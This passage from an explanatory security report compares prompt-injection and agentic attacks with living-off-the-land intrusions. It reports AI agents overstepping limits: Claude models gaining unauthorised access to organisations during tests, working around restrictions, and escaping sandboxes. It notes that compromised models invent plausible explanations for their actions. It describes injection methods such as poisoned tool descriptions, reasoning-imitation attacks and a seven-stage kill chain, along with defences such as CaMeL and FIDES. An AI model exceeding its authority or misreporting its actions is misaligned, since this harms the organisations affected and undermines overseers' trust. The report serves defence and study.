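| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

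A few sentences of policy made a large difference and did little harm to the agents' ordinary work. But the message never changed, and Reflection AI warns that the results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Gray Swan also tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single injection attempts rarely worked, but across injection and three other kinds of misuse, repeated attempts could find a working attack in most scenarios.

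Results for models from Anthropic, which publishes unusually detailed figures, show that persistence helps attackers and that resistance can improve quickly. In a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% for attackers allowed ten attempts and 63% for those allowed a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed over 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that some scenarios resist repeated attacks while others are much weaker than average.

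An agent's vulnerability also depends on the environment it works in. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards.

By July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had reported that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the newer model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test included. However, Anthropic also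 found Opus 5.5 more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Newer or more capable models don't automatically resist attacks better. In the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 26.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and only 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between capability and resistance, and thought a model's family and training mattered more. The tests differ too much in their attacks and tasks to rank models across them. Together they suggest that a company with a well-trained model and a well-written policy can stop most casual injections, but an attacker who can keep trying against an agent with useful tools may still succeed.

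### Chains that change from run to run

LOTL intruders improvise as agents do, but the programs and administrators around them behave fairly predictably. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) contrasts agents with traditional software, which follows fixed code paths. Because an agent's normal work also varies, an unusual sequence of actions is weaker evidence of an attack.

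CrowdStrike locates these attacks in the agent's reasoning, where it decides which tools to use and how. In one of its examples, an attacker publishes a tool for calculating figures, with a description that tells agents to copy an outside address into their emails. The agent doesn't need to call that tool. It reads the description along with all the others and adds the address when it uses the approved mail tool. Nobody has altered the mail tool, so a check of its code or description would find nothing. CrowdStrike still recommends a baseline for each agent and alerts for unexpected changes, much as LOTL defenders would.

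The same input can also produce different chains, because models usually generate text partly at random. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models and found that many didn't work every time. Among the more resistant Claude and GPT models, the rerun succeeded in at least half of cases. An investigator who replays a suspicious ticket and sees the agent behave properly therefore hasn't shown that the ticket is harmless, and a security team can't show that an agent is safe by testing each known attack once. Attackers face the same uncertainty, and those who have to send several versions leave more evidence for defenders.

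Models also leave evidence that an intruder at a keyboard rarely does. Many write out their reasoning before calling a tool, and a harness with access to that text can store it. CrowdStrike advises recording which tools an agent considered and why. In the support-ticket theft, such a record might show that the model gave the ticket as its reason for the second database query, which would help an analyst find out whose instruction the agent was following.

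Investigators can't take an agent's stated reasons at face value. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a compromised model may invent a plausible explanation for what it did, and most of the successful attacks in their competition had to leave no trace in the reply the user saw. The most successful of the 27 strategies they identified, with a 4.3% success rate, was text that imitated the model's own reasoning, although most of the models had their reasoning mode switched off. They add that developers typically don't show users the raw reasoning. The tool-call log is the better record of what happened, and investigators can use the stated reasons as leads to check against it.

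### Injection as malware delivered in stages

Brodt and colleagues propose a third precedent. They argue that prompt injection has grown into a way of delivering malware, which they call promptware. Security analysts often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of stages that an attacker passes through and at which a defender might stop them. The paper adapts this idea to language models in seven stages:

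1. Initial access: the attacker's text reaches the model (prompt injection).
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do things it would otherwise refuse (jailbreaking).
3. Reconnaissance: the model reveals what data and tools are available.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive into later sessions, for example in the assistant's memory or in a stored document.
5. Command and control: the attacker can send new instructions to the compromised application.
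6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the result they wanted, such as stolen data.

Attackers may skip or combine stages. Brodt and colleagues apply the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their count by period lists three attacks with two stages, 11 with three, 13 with four, nine with five and none with more. The total of 22 attacks with at least four stages matches their incident-by-incident table, but the abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and the introduction gives at least fifteen, which is the number for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

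The longer chains are recent. No attack from 2023 had four stages, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from the last period. But many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, and the paper's sample consists of prominent ones, so they show what attackers could do with widely used products more than what criminals usually do. Some stages are still rare. Only two attacks gave the attacker continuing control through prompts alone, and the incident table marks reconnaissance in only one. According to the paper, attackers often plan the later steps in advance for a particular application, so they don't need to explore it first. LOTL intruders usually have to explore, and defenders often detect them while they do.

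The number of stages in an attack is a poor guide to the damage it does. Brodt and colleagues note that initial access may be enough if the injected text asks for something the agent would do anyway. The support-ticket theft needs no jailbreak, because looking up customers and sending messages is the agent's job. It would count as a two-stage attack and still expose the company's customer records.

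Treating injection as malware is more compatible with the LOTL comparison than it seems. The attacker in that comparison brings no malware, but Campbell and Graeber's founding example already relied on scripts that the intruder supplied. The kill chain also gives defenders reasons to keep looking after the first step. For example, they can find and delete an instruction stored in an assistant's memory. The kill chain differs from LOTL experience mainly in one stage, privilege escalation, which now consists of persuading a model, with an uncertain result. In the paper's comparison of four kinds of injection, only prompt injection can produce different outcomes from the same input.

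### Harm with no attacker

LOLBins don't launch attacks on their own, but agents can exceed their authority while doing a task someone legitimately gave them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes Claude models that gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. In October, the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described less serious cases, including one group in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.

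In tests, such behaviour has depended strongly on the task. Reflection AI reports a Gray Swan exercise in which Beam had to solve a hacking puzzle without leaving a permitted area. Beam stayed inside in all five runs when the puzzle could be solved there, but left in four of five when the only solution lay outside. The rates also change quickly between models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers an Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), most of them solvable only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

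Because an agent can misuse its tools without an attacker being involved, suspicious behaviour is weaker evidence of an attack. A genuine living-off-the-land (LOTL) alert means that someone has broken in, so defenders lock accounts and search for other machines the intruder has reached. If they responded the same way to an agent that took a forbidden shortcut because its task was badly specified, they would look for an intruder who doesn't exist and leave the task uncorrected. However, a monitor that watches for forbidden actions works whether or not anyone is behind them, which favours the behavioural methods that LOTL defenders developed.

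### The reply from stolen accounts and phishing

People who think the older defences also work for AI agents can answer that misled operators are nothing new. Defenders have long had to look beyond valid credentials, because an attacker with a stolen administrator's account has them too. Phishing also misleads honest people. An accounts clerk might pay a false invoice after getting an email that appears to come from a director. The clerk uses their own login on their own computer, so the attacker needs no access to the company's systems. Businesses already deal with this risk by training staff, marking external email and requiring a second person to approve large payments.

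The competition results give this reply some support. The most successful strategy was imitating the model's reasoning. The next two were telling the agent to set aside its critical judgement, and offering rewards or threatening punishment. Dziemian and colleagues describe both of these as classic social engineering, and fraudsters put much the same pressure on clerks.

The reply handles credentials and the operator's good faith well, but it gives less support to the LOTL precedent. Phishing often ends with the attacker holding a password, and the LOTL intrusion starts only when the attacker logs in. When a deceived clerk pays the invoice, process logs are unlikely to catch the fraud, and the company depends mainly on its payment rules. The clerk's case is closer to Hardy's compiler than to an intruder running PowerShell, and it suggests remedies similar to those for the compiler.

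A model also differs from a clerk in ways that help both attackers and defenders. Many companies use copies of the same model, so an attacker can practise in private on the model that the victim uses, which nobody can do with a particular clerk. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found one template that, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An employee who realises they have been tricked can warn colleagues, while an agent may read the next poisoned ticket with no record of the last one. But a company could also add a defence to all its agents in an afternoon, such as the policy that Reflection tested, which cut one model's failures from 43.4% to 1.1% on the first set of tasks.

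## The view that limiting tool chains matters more than detecting them

Some injections will get past even a well-trained model, and the LOTL guide admits that some misuse will get past even a careful security team. A company can accept both facts and concentrate on limiting what a misled agent can do. On this view, LOTL shows that defenders should have restricted system tools first, since they spent a decade learning to watch those tools and still rarely caught CISA's red teams.

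Limiting tool chains works better for agents than for people. An administrator can open any program on a machine, and one program can start another, so the company has no single place to control them all. An agent can only request tool calls, which the harness carries out, so the company can check each request before it runs. The check can be written in ordinary code, which doesn't follow instructions in a support ticket.

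*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with the history of SQL injection, which it says parameterised queries solved after attempts to recognise malicious queries had failed. The paper also cites a study of 12 published defences that train a model to resist injected text or try to detect it. Most were originally reported to let almost no attacks through, but attackers who adapted to the defences beat most of them over 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on the principle they recommend.

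### Allowlisting on Windows

Windows has two built-in tools for allowlisting, AppLocker and the newer Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC). Administrators write rules based on a program's name, version, publisher or location, and Windows blocks any program the rules don't permit. This works well against an intruder who brings malware, but a rule that allows everything Microsoft has signed also allows PowerShell.

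Administrators can separately restrict PowerShell to its constrained language mode, in which a user can run ordinary commands but can't call most of the underlying Windows functions that attackers' scripts depend on. When WDAC enforces a policy on scripts, PowerShell applies this mode to any script the policy doesn't trust, which limits an intruder while the administrator's approved scripts keep working.

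Allowlisting was meant to spare defenders from keeping lists of dangerous programs, but LOTL attacks forced them to keep one anyway. Microsoft publishes a list of programs, many of them its own, that attackers can use to get round WDAC. In its alert *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security urged administrators to block the ones they weren't using. BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022), which reproduces a later version of the list, reports that Microsoft advised blocking every listed program unless an organisation specifically needed it. One of these programs compiles web applications, so a company that develops them may need an exception.

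Each exception matters because AppLocker stops controlling a program once it has started. Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker* warns that an allowed program may be able to launch another that the rules would have blocked, and tells administrators to examine each program before allowing it. An intruder may need only one allowed program that can run any code. AppLocker also can't control code, such as Office macros, that runs inside programs that never consult it.

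CISA and its partners recommend allowlisting partly because it helps detection. They argue that writing the rules by business role sends activity through "a narrow path that is easier to monitor" and produces fewer, more relevant alerts. They also advise choosing a small set of administrative tools, logging those in detail, and blocking or alerting on all others. Other measures they recommend limit an intruder even if nobody notices the intrusion: giving administrators elevated rights only for a specific need and a limited time, denying back-end servers internet access by default, and dividing the network into segments to limit how far someone can get with a stolen password.

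### Why adoption stayed partial

Australia's government has published figures on its own agencies' progress. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) promotes eight basic security measures called the Essential Eight and grades organisations on them by maturity level. According to Microsoft's summary, Level 1 requires application control on workstations. Level 2 also requires it on internet-facing servers, along with the use of Microsoft's list of programs to block.

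According to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*, Level 2 has been mandatory since July 2022 for non-corporate Commonwealth agencies, which include the main government departments. Only 15% of entities had reached it across all eight measures in 2024. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) puts the share at 22% a year later. The requirements for application control became stricter in November 2023, which may explain some of the shortfall. These figures don't separate out application control, but Information Age's *Govt agencies fail to report cyber incidents* lists it among the measures where agencies particularly lagged.

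Allowlisting can interfere with ordinary work. Microsoft warns that its own product can block installers, and that badly built policies can slow computers and may cause trouble starting them. ASD's *Windows Defender application control* therefore tells agencies to begin in audit mode, which records what the rules would have blocked without blocking it. Agencies can also have software distributed by the IT department added to the allowlist automatically. Somebody still has to update the rules as software changes, and a project that blocks something staff urgently need may lose support.

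An agent's allowlist should be far easier to maintain, because it might contain ten tools, while a Windows computer has thousands of programs. But it would have the same weakness if one of those tools runs code or opens a command line, because the harness would register only one permitted call even if a whole chain of actions took place inside it.

### Checking each tool call

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes three ways to decide whether a tool call should go ahead: comparing it with the user's task, applying written rules to it, or tracking where the information behind it came from. The comparison usually requires a model to interpret the task, and an attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

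Written rules are the simplest way to limit tool chains. A support agent's rules might let it query the database only for the customer on the current ticket, and send messages only to addresses already in the database. Progent, a system from 2025, takes roughly this approach. A model drafts the rules from the user's request and can revise them as results come in, and fixed code enforces them.

Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, travel, banking and workplace-messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data it reads. Narisetty and colleagues report that Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. They repeated the test with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a sample of tasks from three of the four environments, and the share fell from 25.8% to 4.2%.

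Narisetty and colleagues then wrote an attack on Progent itself. It presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, so that the model drafting the rules would permit it. Only 2.6% of these attacks succeeded, though they suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They call the results preliminary, and the work has not been peer-reviewed.

With Progent, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. In the office environment, where no attack had worked even without Progent, the share of completed tasks still fell from 56.3% to 28.5%.

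Progent checks a tool's name and arguments but doesn't track where the arguments came from, so it can miss a harmful chain of permitted calls. Suppose the support agent's rules let it message any registered customer and look up any customer, since some tickets concern two accounts. An attacker could open an account, then use a ticket to get the agent to look up other people's records and send them to the attacker's registered address. Narisetty and colleagues say the next test should be an attack that uses only authorised actions.

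### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, limits the tool chain itself. One model plans the task from the user's request and writes the plan as code, which a purpose-built interpreter runs. When a step needs information from an email or web page, a separate model with no tools extracts it, and the planning model never reads the text. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return.

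Under this design, the support agent's plan might be to look up the ticket's sender, draft an answer and send it to them. An injected ticket could distort the draft, but it couldn't add a query for other customers' records, so the theft would fail at step 3. However, customers write in about refunds, cancellations, lost parcels and much else, and the planner would have to choose its steps before reading the request.

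CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks that record before a tool uses the data. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within the threat model. It used nearly three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run. Debenedetti and colleagues found two side channels, indirect routes by which information can leak despite the checks. In one, an attacker triggers an error that reveals information. They also left out attacks whose only result is misleading text, such as a false summary.

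AgentDyn, a later benchmark with more open-ended tasks, found further problems with both CaMeL and Progent. Narisetty and colleagues summarise the problems as difficulty assigning the right policy and a tendency to block too much.

### Tracking where data came from

FIDES, developed by Microsoft researchers, is more flexible and lets the agent plan as it goes. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything the agent produces from several sources takes the most restrictive of their labels. Once the model has read untrusted text, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and fixed code refuses any consequential call, such as a bank transfer.

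A single email would therefore disable most agents, so FIDES stores untrusted text in variables and shows the main model only their names. If a user asks the model to send her latest emails to a colleague, it can pass the variable to the messaging tool without reading the emails. A separate model without tools can summarise them and store the result in another variable. The design also lets this second model answer yes-or-no questions for the main model, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, because one word is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. Costa and colleagues tested a version without this last feature.

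In the FIDES test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 planted attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. FIDES let 21 through when it used variables but didn't enforce its rules. A much simpler defence, in which the model discards the tools it doesn't need before starting a task, let 20 through. When FIDES enforced its rules, no attack succeeded.

FIDES reduced the agent's ability to do ordinary work. With no attack present, the undefended agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments, while the agent with FIDES enforcement completed 50%. The largest losses were in banking and messaging, where over 40% of tasks require the agent to decide what to do from what it reads. Many banking tasks ask it to read a file and follow the instructions in it. By design, FIDES blocked most of these tasks because an attacker could have written the file. Some other failures came from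 the model mixing up variables or making unnecessary calls. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, reduced these failures and raised the share of completed travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, built on FIDES in February 2026 with an agent called PRUDENTIA. They tell the model the rules and how its data is labelled, so that it can take both into account when planning. Before it opens a variable, it has to explain why it needs to and which calls it plans to make next.

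In the WASP benchmark, an agent uses copies of GitLab and Reddit while attackers post instructions there. Depending on the model and the site, attacks diverted an undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which also completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent because injected text no longer interfered with its work. But WASP's users only ask the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, which it can do without reading what anyone wrote. A support agent's job is much harder to separate from the text it receives.

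The table gives the main results for each design.

| Design and test | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, with the design | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo, o3 | not given | 0% | 84% | 77% |
| FIDES, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 attacks | 0 attacks | 84% | 50% |
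| PRUDENTIA, WASP (GitLab), o4-mini | 25.0% | 0% | 64.6% | 72.9% |
| PRUDENTIA, WASP (Reddit), o4-mini | 52.8% | 0% | 36.1% | 63.9% |

The zeros may overstate how well the defences work, because most of these tests used a fixed set of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that fixed tests had also made the earlier, text-recognising defences look strong. Deterministic rules are probably harder to beat, since rewording an injection doesn't change its label. An attacker is more likely to look for a mistake in the labels. For example, if a colleague pastes a customer's message into an internal note, the system may label the whole note as trusted, including any injection in the message.

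These designs also treat the agent's tool descriptions as trusted, so they aren't meant to stop an attack through a malicious description, like the one in CrowdStrike's example. The labels also don't prevent harm that involves no attacker. An agent that misunderstands a trusted user's request can still delete the wrong records, although a written rule on the delete tool might prevent this.

The work of adopting each design may decide which ones companies use, as it did with allowlisting. A company can put Progent in front of an existing agent without changing the agent, while CaMeL requires rewriting it. Narisetty and colleagues suggest combining Progent's convenience with a record of where data came from, but they point out that a check limited to tool calls and results can't determine how the model turned a stranger's text into a tool call's argument. *PACE* (2026), short for "provenance-aware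 capability enforcement", is a proposal that combines the two ideas.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

A company can also limit chains without labelling any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that within one session an agent should have at most two of three properties: it can process untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check should supervise it.

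The support agent has all three, because it reads strangers' tickets, queries the customer database and sends messages. The company could remove the agent's access to the database and let it answer only general questions. The company could accept requests only from people it trusts, which would rule out most customers. Or it could have the agent draft replies for a person to send.

The rule is easy to apply because it depends on how the agent is set up, so a developer can check it before the agent reads any tickets. It is blunt for the same reason, since it treats a session with a ticket asking about opening hours exactly like one with a ticket asking for the whole database. Meta allows an agent to change which two properties it has partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta gives worked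 examples but no test results, and presents the rule as a supplement to narrow permissions.

### One rule applied to the support agent

Suppose the company adopts a single rule requiring a person to approve any outgoing message that depends on ticket text. The harness labels each ticket as untrusted and treats whatever the agent decides after reading a ticket as dependent on that ticket.

In the support-ticket theft, the rule does nothing during the first three steps, because no message has left the company. When the agent tries to send the records at step 4, the harness holds the message and shows it to a staff member, who can stop the theft by refusing.

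Suppose a customer asks the company to send a copy of her invoice to her accountant and gives the accountant's address. Her ticket also supplies both the request and the recipient, so the harness holds this message too. The code can't tell the two cases apart, because the difference is whether the person asking has a right to the records. Staff can check that the invoice is hers, but she has to wait until they do.

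Taken literally, the rule also stops almost everything else the agent does. If a customer asks when his parcel will arrive, the answer depends on his question, so someone would have to approve that reply too, and the agent could only draft replies.

The company could add an exception based on a policy that both Costa and colleagues and Kolluri and colleagues use. A message may go out without approval if every recipient is allowed to read the data in it. The customer may read his own delivery record, so the reply about the parcel goes straight to the address on his account. The accountant's copy still needs approval, and so does any message sending other customers' records to the attacker, who has no right to read them. Opening an account wouldn't help the attacker, since data that combines several customers' records may go only to people allowed to read all of them.

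The exception still allows some misuse, because an injected ticket can change what the reply says as long as the reply contains only data its recipient may see. The company also has to keep an up-to-date record of who may read each kind of data, and similar upkeep held back allowlisting on Windows.

### Approving without reading

All of these approaches can hand difficult cases to a person, as many agents already do routinely. Kolluri and colleagues cite GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant that reads files on its own but asks its user to approve most other actions. They warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without thinking. Meta also notes that its rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

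Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals each agent needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed about 48. FIDES needed about 19, because it asked only when a call broke a rule. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 37 and PRUDENTIA 19, though PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

The agents also differed in how many tasks they could complete without any approvals. With o3-mini, the agent that always asked completed 24.3% of tasks, FIDES 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%. These results make the losses in the earlier tests look less severe, since those tests compared a defended agent that could not ask for approval with an undefended one that had no restrictions.

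PRUDENTIA reduces the number of approvals by sometimes asking the user whether she trusts a piece of data, instead of asking her to approve each action. If she wants it to work through an email that lists ten jobs, it can ask her once whether she trusts the email and then do all ten. But if she wrongly trusts a malicious email, that one mistake permits everything in it, whereas separate prompts would have given her ten chances to notice.

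All of these figures hold only if people approve legitimate requests and refuse attacks, which Kolluri and colleagues didn't test. They leave the design of the prompts to future work, and warn that an attacker may try to manipulate what a prompt shows. They suggest displaying the data's labels and origin, which an attacker can't alter.

For the support agent, the approval prompt should show the recipient, the records attached and the part of the ticket that asked for them. Even so, a reviewer who has approved sending hundreds of invoices to accountants may barely look at the next request. For the riskiest messages, the company could have someone call the customer on a number already on file, as businesses do with large payments.

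Limits can also make an attack easier to detect. CISA and its partners advise logging attempts to use restricted tools as well as successful uses, and an agent's harness should likewise log the calls it refuses. A refused attempt to send forty customers' records to an unknown address is worth investigating, even though the agent may only have been confused.

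## Who does the chaining in the recorded incidents

The attacks a company is likely to face should partly determine how much it spends on baselines, a more resistant model or limits to tool chains. The older LOTL methods fit best when an attacker's own agent works through familiar system programs (case 1) or when an intruder uses an AI tool already on the victim's machine (case 2). They fit worst when a stranger's text misleads a company's agent (case 3) or when an agent does damage with no attacker behind it (case 4).

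Public reports up to late November 2026 describe case 1 far more often than the other three. Case 2 has a handful of incidents with real victims. Most published examples of case 3 are demonstrations or attempts, and case 4 includes two breaches of outside organisations by agents that were only supposed to take a test.

### Attackers who bring their own agents

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about thirty organisations at once. AI agents did roughly 80–90% of the work. By the following summer attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. In July 2026 the GitHub user Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language. A planner agent breaks the goal into tasks, worker agents carry them out with security tools, and the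 planner uses the results to choose the next step.

ARTEX has no language model of its own, so it sends its requests to an outside one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, reports that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models. These were capable and fairly cheap, and showed no guardrails against requests framed as penetration testing.

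Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Autumn-27, who said the tool was for authorised tests, withdrew it on 8 October, a day after CrowdStrike linked it to a break-in at a South Korean finance company. By then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies. In early November researchers found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet.

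Much of what ARTEX does after a break-in would be familiar to a LOTL defender. The FBI lists among its methods the use of valid accounts, PowerShell scripts that survey a Windows network, and cloud administration interfaces. In one intrusion the agents checked which Windows machines lacked CrowdStrike's monitoring software, as a careful human intruder might. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers such intrusions. In one, the attackers used a business application's own notification feature to send test emails to more than 1,300 employees, according to @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, a Japanese article on Google's findings.

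Few of these intrusions would count as LOTL under Wueest and Anand's strict definition, though. The FBI also saw attackers install remote-control programs and web shells, small programs planted on a web server that let an intruder run commands there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports Microsoft's view that ARTEX introduces no new techniques and relies on common penetration-testing tools. Most of those tools don't belong to the victim, so defenders can look for known bad files as well as odd behaviour, which makes these attacks easier to find than a pure LOTL intrusion.

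### How much the agents decided

Attackers still make some of the decisions. CrowdStrike says VAPOR PANDA, a China-linked group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at key points. It confirmed further activity by the attackers after break-ins at nine of them.

The division of labour was clearer in a campaign that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, described in July. A Chinese-speaking attacker used Telegram to direct an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent looked for targets, found exploit tools and launched attacks by itself, but Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to the attacker's manual work. IT Brew reports that the attacker tried more than 460 targets and that Unit 42 could confirm only three successes.

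Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a more independent system that Google found, called exploit_agent. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes and launches an attack. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the search for flaws and their exploitation without a human in the loop. But exploit_agent breaks in with code it has written, so the most autonomous attacker on record is a poor example of living off the land.

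An intrusion described in Google's September report is closer to LOTL. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a group of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written playbooks. The agents fixed their own errors and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. Their traffic came from the victim's own internet addresses, so it looked legitimate.

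In all of these campaigns, a hostile person chose the goal, no matter how much of the chaining the agents did. A defender who finds such a campaign can therefore respond as they would to any LOTL alert.

### Speed and noise

Agents run by attackers leave different logs than a person at a keyboard does. In one of Google's cases, @IT reports, ARTEX produced 27 log events in 23 seconds while checking the permissions of a stolen Amazon cloud account. On Microsoft's cloud, it wrote a test file to storage and deleted it within 400 milliseconds. In a third case, a database attack left 240 log events, including errors that suggested several agents had overwritten one another's work.

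Other investigators describe similar traces. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, a Unit 42 report from November, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools across several platforms but left "distinct operational traces". Google says the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". Its security team has written detection rules based on ARTEX's behaviour and the volume of its activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

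The advice to defenders is much like that in the LOTL guide. Help Net Security's article on ARTEX relays a recommendation to look for one source that logs in as several service accounts, or one application that requests access to several Microsoft cloud services in a short time. Blocking IP addresses helps little because the agents keep changing theirs. The FBI also reports that endpoint protection, an older defence, stopped several attempts to move on to the servers that control a Windows network.

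Speed is the harder problem. The table lists times that various investigators have published. These times measure different things, and some are only the fastest examples.

| Intrusion | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from Microsoft cloud accounts with leaked credentials | Searching GitHub to stealing data | 5 minutes in one case |
| ARTEX campaign investigated by Google | First compromised account to deep system access | About 4 hours normally, 15 minutes at the fastest |
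| ARTEX intrusions in the FBI's alert | First targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours in some cases |
| Credential theft in Google's September report | Theft of thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours |
| Company network investigated by Unit 42 | Breach of the network | Under 10 hours |
| Barracuda | Compromise of about 10 cloud accounts before detection | 44 hours |

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes the Unit 42 case in the table. A specialist told eSecurity Planet, in *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, that each platform may have had its own controls, but the connections between them created the path. For example, an account on a code repository can lead to control of cloud systems through an automated workflow that both trust. An attacker's agent can find such a route by trying each new credential to see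 what it opens, as a person would, but faster.

On 16 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *Barracuda Hacked Amid Surge in Artex-Powered Cyberattacks* that Barracuda, which sells security products, had been breached. According to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, the breach began with an unused cloud key, and the agents moved from one system and token to the next. The attackers had almost two days before the company noticed. A company can still learn about a noisy agent after the fact, but if it takes two days to notice, it will mostly be working out what it has lost.

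@IT concludes that companies should restrict in advance what an intruder can reach, and Google's consultants recommend short-lived credentials and a cap on how many messages a business application can send. A cap would have limited how many of the 1,300 employees received the email, whether or not anyone saw the alert. Case 1 therefore supports the view that limits matter more than detection, although it concerns the victim's systems and not the tools of the victim's own agent.

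The noise may also be temporary. Google expects stealthier, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report. Google sells security services, and such forecasts are hard to check, but an attacker can easily make an agent less noisy by slowing it down.

Some discoveries came from sources that LOTL defenders rarely had. Anthropic could see the 2025 campaign because the attackers' commands came from its own model, whereas Microsoft can't watch every use of PowerShell. Attackers can avoid this monitoring by choosing a less supervised model, and the FBI's finding about DeepSeek suggests that many do. From 3 October to 5 November, Amazon ran decoy servers that imitated popular AI services. Attackers' agents sent them requests containing records of the attackers' campaigns, including the theft of keys to pay for more model use. Google found exploit_agent because someone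 had left its server exposed to the internet.

### Intruders who use the victim's AI tools

Elastic, which makes security monitoring software, has reported some of the clearest examples of case 2. According to DQ Channels, its threat report for April to September 2026 describes attackers who ran commands through Claude Code on Windows and the ChatGPT desktop application on macOS. In one incident, a command read an internal infrastructure document, then extracted passwords from the macOS keychain.

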